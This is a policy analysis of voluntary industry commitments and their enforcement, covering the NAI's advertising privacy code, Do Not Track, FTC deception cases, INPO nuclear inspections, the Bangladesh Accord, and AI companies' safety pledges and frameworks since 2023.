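In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was "too soon" to conclude that anyone could write a workable privacy law (FTC, 2001). Most people involved had expected Congress to vote on one, probably in 2002, according to eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation*. Muris also promised to spend 50% more on protecting privacy under existing laws. The threat of a new law therefore fell, but companies that broke their privacy promises had more reason to fear FTC action.

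The table shows the NAI's membership, based on Dixon's lists up to 2007 and on what the Network Advertising Initiative (2010) reported to the FTC. From 2002 to 2007, the NAI also had associate members, who did not have to follow the rules.

| Date | Full members | Associate members |
|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | 12 | 0 |
| November 2001 | 5 | 0 |
| November 2002 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2003 | 2 | 2 |
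| November 2004 | 4 | 2 |
| November 2005 | 7 | 17 |
| November 2006 | 8 | 17 |
| August 2007 | 10 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 40 | 0 |

The dot-com crash could instead explain the collapse. In ClickZ's *Behavioral Targeting Firms to Reassess Self-Regulation Rules*, Trevor Hughes, the NAI's director, dated the group's low point to the worst of the crash. Five of the twelve names on the 2000 list belonged to one internet group, CMGI, whose advertising business fell apart. Full membership also began to recover in 2004, about two years before the FTC took up the subject again.

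But two networks that survived the crash, 24/7 Media and L90, became associates in 2002, which let them keep the NAI's name without its obligations. Privacy groups whose members were not dot-coms faded too. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) recounts that the executives' group handed over its work in 2002. The Individual Reference Services Group, which included the credit bureaus Equifax and Experian, dissolved in September 2001, saying that a financial privacy law had made its rules unnecessary. Gellman and Dixon call this explanation deceptive because they believe the law did not cover the group's members. They overstate the case, since a federal court had ruled that spring that regulations under the law did restrict credit bureaus' sale of personal details, and the group had sued to block those regulations.

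Associate membership of the NAI carried no duties, and it attracted some of the worst companies in the business, a clear case of adverse selection. Several associates distributed adware, software that displays adverts on people's computers and was often installed without proper consent. In November 2006 the FTC announced that one of them, Zango, would pay $3 million to settle charges that it had installed adware this way. That month the NAI's website listed Zango as a member in good standing.

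Enforcement of the rules also weakened. The NAI had engaged TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, to handle complaints. In March 2002 TRUSTe reported receiving 30 complaints, all about opting out. From 2003 it published only the complaints it had resolved, and from September 2006 it reported nothing about the NAI. In 2005 TRUSTe was an associate member of the NAI. Dixon found no public evidence that anyone had carried out the audits.

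Meanwhile, the rules stayed as they were in 2000. The opt-out was a cookie, so people who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted their request not to be tracked. Some companies had begun using files that remained after people deleted ordinary cookies, and the rules did not cover those files. Dixon did not know whether any NAI members used them.

### The revival

In November 2006 two consumer groups complained to the FTC about online advertising. The FTC held another workshop a year later, and in December 2007 its staff proposed principles for the industry. The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) adopted a new code in December 2008, at least partly in response, according to WilmerHale's *NAI Releases Behavioral Advertising Self-Regulatory Principles*. The New York Times reported that the group hoped "to head off potential legislation", in an article reproduced in beSpacific's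 *The Network Advertising Initiative's Self-Regulatory Code of Conduct 2008*. Harbour (2009) wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* that the industry had been inattentive for years, until the complaint revived the FTC's interest and, as a result, the industry's.

This revival is better evidence than the earlier collapse that the threat of law mattered. The NAI grew from 15 to 40 members in about 18 months, during a recession in which American online advertising revenue fell slightly, so a booming market can't explain the growth. But tracking-based advertising may have grown faster than the rest.

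The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) answered its critics by describing its new enforcement system. In 2009 three of its lawyers reviewed members' contracts and privacy policies, interviewed their managers and engineers, and tested their opt-outs. They found ten companies that had not disclosed how long they kept data. Six corrected this by the end of the year, and the other four promised to. Of 1,621 messages from the public, 113 concerned problems with members' compliance. The NAI could expel a company or refer it to the FTC. It estimated that its members accounted for 85% of tracking-based advertising activity on the 100 busiest American websites.

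The NAI made these findings about its own members. *Lacking in Facts, Independence, and Credibility*, a critique of a later compliance report, accepted that the NAI reported regularly but did not accept that its audits were independent or its results credible. Even so, outsiders could learn much more about members' conduct than in 2006.

This time the NAI has stayed active, and its *Annual Report* argues that self-regulation can "complement and strengthen statutory regimes". But state privacy laws have since given companies other reasons to belong, so the industry has faced more pressure than it did in 2002.

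### Do Not Track

Privacy advocates wanted something simpler than opt-out cookies. With Do Not Track, a browser would attach a short signal to every page request indicating that the user did not want to be tracked. The name echoed the Do Not Call registry, which telemarketers had to obey by law, but advertising companies were free to ignore the browser signal.

On 23 February 2012 the Obama administration proposed a privacy bill of rights and said it would work with Congress on legislation. The same day, the White House's *We Can't Wait* announced that companies delivering nearly 90% of tracking-based adverts, including Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL, had agreed to act on Do Not Track and would be "subject to FTC enforcement". Out-Law's *US advertisers commit to developing targeted ad control tools for browsers* reported that the Digital Advertising Alliance, created by the NAI and the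 main advertising trade associations, expected the system to be working within nine months.

The Alliance promised less than the name "Do Not Track" suggested. It would honour a signal only if users had chosen it themselves after reading that companies might still collect some data. Companies could collect data for market research and product development, among other purposes. Hunton's *Digital Advertising Alliance Supports Browser-Based Choice Mechanism* quotes the Alliance's lawyer calling "Do Not Track" a misnomer.

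In May 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. The Alliance told companies they need not honour it, because Microsoft had made the choice instead of the user. This objection was fair, since the Alliance had said in February that the choice must be the user's. Its lawyers' objection to Firefox was weaker. They complained that Firefox did not warn users that some collection would continue, but those users had plainly made a choice by ticking a box that read "Tell websites I do not want to be tracked".

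The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, had meanwhile gathered companies, regulators and privacy advocates to define how the signal should work. For *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes (2014) interviewed several participants. After more than two years, the group had not agreed on what "tracking" meant. Some members thought collecting the data was wrong in itself, while others saw it as essential to their business. Tene and Hughes suspect that Microsoft's decision ended talks that had already stalled. Hughes had directed the NAI, but their account criticises the whole process, including the W3C's inexperience with political disputes.

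The Alliance left the talks in September 2013. The W3C closed the group in January 2019, and its final note, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, cites insufficient deployment of the signal. By then almost seven years had passed, and the pledge, which was due to be met within nine months, was still unmet.

The threat of regulation explains this failure less well than it explains the NAI's revival, because the industry missed its deadline while Senator Jay Rockefeller was still pressing for a Do Not Track law. In the terms of the earlier expected-cost example, the threat was strong enough to get the industry to make a promise but too weak to make keeping it worthwhile, especially once Microsoft's default made the promise more expensive.

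At Rockefeller's hearing in April 2013, Mastria (2013), in *A Status Update on the Development of Voluntary Do-Not-Track Standards*, testified for the Alliance that its opt-out tools already met the goals of Rockefeller's bill, but also that legislation could stifle innovation, reduce competition and add unnecessary costs. When a company resists a law that requires what it already does, that is a sign that its voluntary measures are meant to forestall regulation. But the Alliance may have had other reasons to object, since the bill, which never passed, might also have imposed paperwork or forbidden a better method later.

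California later made a similar signal binding. In 2018 Google, Facebook and three telecommunications companies each gave $200,000 to fight a ballot measure on privacy, although Facebook dropped its opposition that April. The legislature passed a privacy law in exchange for the measure's withdrawal. The state's rules require businesses to treat a browser signal called Global Privacy Control as a request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle charges that included ignoring this signal.

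### How a promise becomes enforceable

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It gives the FTC a way to enforce some voluntary promises, and the agency is using the same power in its 2026 inquiry into AI companies. A typical case over a broken promise has several steps:

1. A company makes a public statement about its conduct, for example in a privacy policy. Saying that it follows an industry code counts too, and the NAI required every member to say so publicly.
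2. The company does something different, so that the statement is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive, as the government did in the tobacco fraud case.
3. The FTC shows that the difference is material, meaning that it would probably affect a consumer's decision about the product. It normally presumes this when the company made the claim expressly.
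4. The company usually settles and accepts an order, often for 20 years, that forbids further deception and may require outside assessments.
5. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek a fine for each violation.

Google was already under such an order when the White House event took place. In 2011 it had settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises by using Gmail customers' information in a new social network, Buzz. The order barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices or its compliance with privacy programmes.

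Google also told users of Apple's Safari browser that Safari's default settings had the same effect as opting out of Google's advertising cookie. Safari blocked most such cookies but allowed them when someone submitted a form, and Google's code exploited this exception by submitting an invisible form. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student who also took part in the W3C talks, discovered the practice and published his findings six days before the White House event.

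In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, about four hours of its revenue that year, without admitting liability. It was then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for breaking one of its orders. The FTC relied partly on Google's claim to follow the NAI's code, which required members to disclose how they collected data. The voluntary code therefore helped bring about the fine, but only because Google was already under an order.

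In November 2011 the FTC charged that Facebook had made some information public after users had set it to private, and had falsely told users that outside apps received only the data the apps needed. Facebook settled without paying anything. The order, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy practices every two years.

In 2017 assessors hired by Facebook reported that its privacy controls were working. The next year journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app that also collected information about its users' friends. The FTC investigated, and in July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, for violating an earlier FTC privacy order. Among other things, the FTC charged that Facebook let people believe they could restrict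 information to their friends while sharing it with apps those friends used. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too lenient.

### What deception law cannot reach

The FTC could act against Google because the company had made Safari users a specific statement that anyone with the right skills could test. A company that says only that it takes privacy seriously has promised almost nothing it could break. The Do Not Track pledge was more precise, but its conditions would have given companies a strong defence, and the FTC never fined an advertiser for ignoring the signal.

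Even a company that clearly deceives consumers usually receives only an FTC order the first time, as Facebook did. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it harder for the FTC to recover money for consumers in such cases. Misled consumers cannot sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act themselves, though some state laws let them sue over similar conduct. If the FTC is short of staff or its leaders have other priorities, a broken promise may have no legal consequences.

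A company can also avoid liability by promising less. From 2014, California required many websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track signals, but not to honour them. Many companies wrote in their privacy policies that they did not respond to the signals. Those statements were true, so the FTC could not call them deceptive.

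## Nuclear power and garment factories: two commitments with means of enforcement

The FTC can act on a broken promise only after a company has misled its customers. American nuclear utilities and international clothing brands tried to catch unsafe conduct earlier, using inspectors backed by people who could penalize companies that ignored the inspectors. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Brands and trade unions signed the Bangladesh Accord in May 2013, three weeks after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people.

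### How INPO works

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards in addition to meeting the government's. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees gave the first detailed account of the self-regulation that followed and judged it a surprising success. He wrote that each utility had behaved like an "independent barony" before the accident, but that the utilities then united against the threat that the unsafe companies among them posed to all.

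The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people, a third of them permanent inspectors and the rest on loan from the industry, some for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing their report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at training, maintenance and how the plant dealt with mistakes.

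INPO then rated the site from 1, the best, to 5. Every November its president met the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them the rating of every site. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

Highly rated plants also paid less to insure against damage. The utilities jointly own the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could look at the ratings but not keep copies. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover. Federal law gave the utilities another reason to watch one another, because every reactor owner must contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now more than $100 million per reactor.

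INPO has no legal authority over its members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, has that authority. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that NRC inspectors could read INPO's reports at a plant but could not remove them or base regulatory action on them.

### Peach Bottom

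Much of INPO's reputation for toughness comes from its dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to a director of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. Austin, one of the company's top executives, forwarded the letter to the NRC, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin 1988).

INPO's inspectors found declining performance at the plant in December 1984 and told the company's two most senior executives. A year later they rated the plant 5, the lowest grade, and Pate wrote that its standards were "unacceptably low". He met the executives privately in April 1986. The NRC was also complaining, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. The plant had kept running throughout, and INPO raised its rating to 4 the same month after finding improvement in some areas.

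On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. In later interviews by the company, people reported that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights there. The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns had prompted the shutdown. According to Pate's letter, however, Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional. The engineers told management what they saw, and when nothing changed they told the NRC.

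INPO had more influence after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric asked it to form a panel of industry advisers, then submitted a recovery plan that blamed the operators, without properly consulting the panel. Pate told a committee of the board that the real causes were in the company's head office and that any improvement was unlikely to last. When INPO asked to see the interviews, the company refused at first, then let one INPO manager read them at its headquarters. In his 1988 letter, Pate complained that no one in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held accountable. He asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's senior managers, and he sent copies for every director. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

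INPO therefore identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown but could not make the company fix it. Peer pressure worked much better once the plant was closed and the company was losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to restart. The insurer had access to INPO's evaluations from 1984, as a condition of cover, but nothing in Pate's chronology suggests that the insurer forced a change.

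### Better performance, with several possible causes

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. They now average above 90%, according to a 2025 GAO report. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980, and usually one or none by the late 1990s. The oil spill commission also reported a sixfold fall since the 1980s in what it called collective radiation accident rates.

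INPO probably deserves some of the credit, since it spread good practice among companies that had previously shared little. But every utility joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and owners closed some of the worst plants. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and a few large companies bought reactors from smaller utilities. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated that these changes alone raised plants' output by about 10%.

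High output is also an imperfect sign of safety, because a company can raise it temporarily by postponing an inspection. The absence of another meltdown is weak evidence too. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a passage saying that the NRC had put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%. If that estimate was right, there was about an even chance of avoiding one for twenty years even if nothing improved.

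### Secrecy and Davis-Besse

INPO keeps its ratings and reports confidential. Confidentiality makes workers and managers more likely to admit mistakes to a visiting engineer, because campaigners and lawyers will never read the notes. It also makes it easier to show low marks to a meeting of chief executives.

The secrecy, however, also keeps some safety information from the public. GAO found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One concerned relief valves that could leak and disable a safety system. These cases were few compared with the roughly 90 notices the NRC issued each year, and GAO found no evidence that the agency was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut back one kind of special team inspection because INPO was doing similar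 work.

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The hole was about four inches by five, and six inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Only a thin stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, still held back the high-pressure water. An NRC team found that signs of corrosion had been present since at least 1998. In late 2001 the agency's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection, but after the owner, FirstEnergy, objected, the agency let it run until February 2002.

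An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force blamed the NRC, the owner and the wider industry for failing to follow up on relevant experience at other reactors. Circulating such experience was one of INPO's main jobs. INPO's inspectors should have visited Davis-Besse at least once while the lid was corroding, but its reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the inspectors missed the problem or raised it without effect. The NRC later fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, a sanction that INPO had no power to impose.

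### Lobbying the regulator

INPO inspects plants and leaves lobbying to a separate trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. The oil spill commission thought this separation essential and wanted any similar body for drilling to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which had a record of opposing safety rules. But the same utilities fund both nuclear organisations, and the lobbyists can cite the inspectors' success.

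The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (July 2025) asked the NRC to cut its 49 routine inspection procedures by 70%, on the evidence that about 11 of them accounted for 80% of violations. It also asked the NRC to let plants run the mock attacks that test their guards, and to stop recording whether a problem reflected a weak safety culture, partly because this was "redundant" to programmes such as INPO's. The institute said that the NRC played an essential role and that it wanted to modernise the agency.

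The industry got much of what it asked for. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* announced changes in March 2026. Together with others already made or proposed, they cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The next month the agency decided to hand the mock attacks over to plant owners by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Congress and President Trump had also pressed the agency to change, so lobbying was not the only cause.

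Spending less time on inspections that rarely find anything makes sense, unless plants behave well in those areas because they expect an inspector. An NRC employee told CNN that the agency's inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified the cuts by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A voluntary programme that began four decades ago as an addition to regulation has thus become an argument for less of it. INPO's reviews may be more intrusive, but at Peach Bottom they achieved little until the NRC closed the plant.

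### What the Bangladesh Accord required

Clothing brands had relied on private audits since the 1990s. An auditor typically spent a day or two at a factory, checking wages, hours and fire exits, and gave a confidential report to the buyer or the factory. Auditors had visited two of the factories inside Rana Plaza but had not checked whether the building was sound. In 2012 a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, received a respected safety certificate a few weeks before a fire there killed more than 250 people. At Tazreen Fashions, near Dhaka, an auditor had warned Walmart of serious risks in 2011, and a fire killed at least 117 people the following year. Walmart said it had stopped approving the factory, but one of its suppliers was still placing orders there.

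The Bangladesh Accord was a contract between brands and trade unions. More than 200 brands eventually signed, including H&M and Inditex, the owner of Zara, and it covered some 1,600 factories. Its main terms were:

- Independent engineers would inspect every covered factory for structural, fire and electrical hazards, and the Accord's office would publish the results with a schedule for repairs.
- Brands would pay for the inspections in proportion to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each.
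- Factory owners would make the repairs, and brands would ensure that they could afford to, through prices, loans or other help.
- Every brand would stop buying from a factory that refused to cooperate, after warnings.
- Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe, and would keep their pay for up to six months during repairs.

A union that thought a brand had broken these terms could complain to a committee of brands and unions with a neutral chairman from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take the dispute to arbitration, a private hearing that ends in a binding decision. A court in the brand's home country could enforce that decision under an international treaty.

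### The Alliance and the arbitration cases

Gap said it would sign only if the brands changed how disputes could reach the courts, because it feared American lawsuits. In July 2013, Walmart, Gap, Target and other mainly North American companies instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance also called its five-year commitment binding, but no union signed it, so unions had no contract to enforce, though the Alliance itself could pursue a member for unpaid fees.

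| | Private audits | Alliance | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the commitment | Each brand alone | About 28 companies | More than 200 brands, with unions |
| Who could enforce it against a brand | Usually nobody | The Alliance, for fees | Unions, through arbitration |
| Were results public? | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Share of hazards repaired | Unknown | 93% by the end of 2018 | About 85% by spring 2018, over 90% by 2020 |

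The unions used the arbitration clause twice in the first five years. In 2016 two global union federations brought claims at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague against two brands, whose names remain confidential. The federations said the brands had failed to make suppliers complete repairs on time and had failed to help them pay for the work. The arbitrators ruled in September 2017 that the claims could go ahead, and both brands settled within a few months. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories.

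That is a small sum for a multinational retailer, but it went to the work the brand had promised to support, while FTC fines go to the Treasury. There may have been only two cases in five years because the threat of arbitration made other brands comply, or because unions could not afford to bring more. The second explanation is plausible because the proceedings were long and the lawyers expensive.

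The Alliance's record casts doubt on legal liability as the explanation for the Accord's success. Without that liability, the Alliance reported repairing a similar share of hazards, though in fewer than half as many factories and by its own count. The two groups also shared many suppliers, so the Alliance benefited from repairs that the Accord demanded. Both groups could cut a factory off from most of its foreign customers, and each removed more than 90 factories from its approved list.

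That sanction fell on factory owners, whereas arbitration was aimed at the brands, which might otherwise have kept a cheap but unsafe supplier or left the supplier to pay for all the repairs. High repair rates are therefore weak evidence on whether arbitration was necessary. Arbitration would matter most when public attention had faded and a brand wanted to leave, and the Alliance closed at the end of its first term.

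### Repairs, deaths and costs

The first round of inspections found more than 80,000 hazards in about 1,100 factories, and engineers recommended evacuating some buildings immediately. The Accord eventually delivered most of the promised repairs, but most factories missed their deadlines, often because owners delayed expensive work such as installing fire doors and sprinklers or strengthening columns.

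No disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza has happened in the industry since, though such collapses were rare before 2013 too. The inspections also had gaps. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory the Accord covered, and killed 13 people. The Accord added boilers to its inspections only afterwards.

The economists Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath compared garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi industries before and after 2013, and found that conditions in garment factories improved substantially. Their comparison includes the effects of everything that changed after the collapse, including the Alliance, new labour laws and a large rise in the minimum wage, so it cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the Accord.

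In a more rigorous test, run with the Alliance, Laura Boudreau randomly chose half of 84 factories for buyers to enforce a Bangladeshi law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. Those factories complied with the law more fully and did somewhat better on measures of safety, and she found no sign that productivity or wages suffered. Better-managed factories improved most. This is good evidence that pressure from buyers can make factories obey a law that the government had not enforced. However, the experiment covered only the committee law and did not test whether a contract with unions works better than an agreement among retailers.

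Brands were less generous about costs. Mark Anner, who studies the clothing trade, calculated in 2018 that the prices buyers paid Bangladeshi suppliers had fallen by about 13% since Rana Plaza. Factory owners were therefore paying for repairs while earning less on each garment. The promise to make repairs affordable was the vaguest of the brands' main duties, and unions would have struggled to prove any but a flagrant breach.

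### The factory owners' campaign

Factory owners had not signed the Bangladesh Accord, but they had to obey its inspectors or lose their customers. Their trade association, whose members have great influence in Bangladeshi politics, argued that foreigners had no right to supervise the country's main export industry indefinitely. It wanted the Accord's work in Bangladesh to end when its first term did, in 2018. Brands and unions had already agreed to extend it because many repairs were unfinished and the government's own inspectors were not ready to take over.

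A factory that the Accord had cut off went to court, and in 2018 the High Court ordered the Accord's Dhaka office to close by the end of November. The Accord appealed, won several delays and in May 2019 agreed to hand over its work. A new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in June 2020. Factory owners, brands and unions have equal numbers of seats on its board, so the companies being inspected now help to oversee the inspections.

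The brands' obligations almost ended in 2021. After a three-month extension, brands and unions signed a new agreement that September that kept binding arbitration, and they have since extended the model to Pakistan. Arbitrators could hold a brand to its contract wherever it was based, but inspectors still needed the Bangladeshi authorities' permission to enter a factory. The factory owners weakened the arrangement by attacking the inspections, which depended on local law.

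### What the two have in common, and what they needed

INPO and the Bangladesh Accord both sent experts to inspect sites in person, and under both systems someone other than the company inspected could seriously penalize violations. A nuclear plant could be penalized by the NRC and, potentially, its insurer; a garment factory by most of its foreign buyers acting together; and a brand by an arbitrator. INPO shares its ratings only within the industry, which suits pressure among executives who know one another. The Accord, by contrast, published its findings, because unions and campaigners could not press a brand about hazards they didn't know existed.

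INPO covered few enough companies that all their chief executives could meet in one room. The companies ran similar reactors, and in 1979 most had a local monopoly, so they didn't lose customers by sharing safety lessons. They could also usually pass their costs on to electricity users. The oil spill commission warned that an INPO for oil would be harder to build because drilling companies were more varied and guarded their technology more closely. The Accord was able to work with many more companies, but it relied on a contract instead of the kind of trust the utilities had built up, and its buyers had enormous power over their suppliers.

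Both industries also had accidents that nobody could hide, and outsiders blamed the whole industry for them. Less visible harms, such as chemical plants' routine emissions, put much less pressure on competitors to police each other. Anyone proposing to copy these designs for AI would need a substitute for any of these conditions that the AI industry lacks.

INPO is having trouble recruiting companies that did not experience the Three Mile Island accident. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, although others were considering it. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said the company could not commit fully to INPO's framework until it knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

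## AI companies' safety pledges since 2023 and what became of them

AI companies began making formal safety promises to governments in 2023, without the inspectors and penalties that supported INPO and the Bangladesh Accord. They have since written their own safety frameworks, and six signed the White House Accord. All of these pledges are voluntary, although some laws now require the largest developers to publish a framework.

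### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and one another
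- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model
- reward outsiders who reported flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models could and could not do
- study AI's risks to society
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues. Some called for outside oversight, but the journalists O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the companies had not specified who would audit them or hold them accountable.

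The July commitments also applied only to models more powerful overall than anything then on the market. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore have released model after model that the commitments didn't cover. The September version fixed this by comparing each new model with the company's own previous best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence of what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. One indicator was whether a company empowered its trust and safety team. A company scored the point only if its own publications identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports. Two of them separately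 scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it already had commercial reasons to do. No company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

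The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had done what it promised, which does not prove that it broke the promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security has reason not to describe it in detail. Some of the 11 mostly used other companies' models and had few weights of their own to protect. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so companies can disclose something without helping thieves.

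Some scores were too generous. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other actions worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them had no models that produced either. The eight companies that did have such models averaged 84%.

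The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes guidance on keeping such commitments, which may have helped its members. But they were also among the biggest AI developers, and the commitments suited their businesses better than that of a company like Salesforce. The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher, averaging 69% against 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better.

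If they are right, part of a high score reflects what a company would have done without any pledge. The study cannot show how large that part is, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that did not sign. The researchers recommend that companies report, six months after making a pledge, what they have done about each commitment and whether they would have done it without the pledge. The White House had not asked for such a report.

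### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

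Outsiders could check this promise more easily than most of those from 2023, because it named a document and a deadline. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks by December 2025. They included all six that later signed the White House Accord. France's Mistral and South Korea's Samsung were among the eight that METR did not list. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft for the Paris summit. It then missed its own deadline for a final version, which it published in August 2025.

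*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the 12 published frameworks with 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%, so criteria that no AI company meets don't fully explain the low scores. Most of the companies had not specified the level of capability at which they would pause development, although they had promised in Seoul to define intolerable risks.

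Companies and critics have also disagreed about whether particular actions broke the Seoul promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document about the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitment to be open about its safety testing. Google told Time that it was keeping its public commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing test results and named nobody to settle such disputes.

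### How a safety framework works

Most safety frameworks follow the same steps:

1. The company lists abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold for each ability.
3. It tests its models during development to see whether they are near the threshold.
4. It specifies the safeguards a model needs once it crosses the threshold, such as stronger protection against theft or filters that block dangerous requests.
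5. If the safeguards are not ready, it delays release, further training or both.

Like DuPont's 1975 promise about CFCs, an AI company's safety framework becomes expensive to keep only once the danger appears, which happens when a model becomes too capable for the company's safeguards. AI companies have improved on DuPont's promise by naming tests and thresholds in advance, but they still usually run the tests and interpret the results themselves.

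### How the frameworks changed

| Company | Original promise | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind the models' abilities (September 2023) | Drops the unilateral promises to pause; adds regular risk reports (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Release a model only if its risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards (December 2023) | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards (April 2025) |
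| Google | Hold back release or development, or take other precautions, if safeguards are not ready (May 2024) | Says its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones (February 2025) |
| Meta | Stop developing a model if it cannot reduce a "critical" risk (February 2025) | Adds loss of control to the risks covered (April 2026) |

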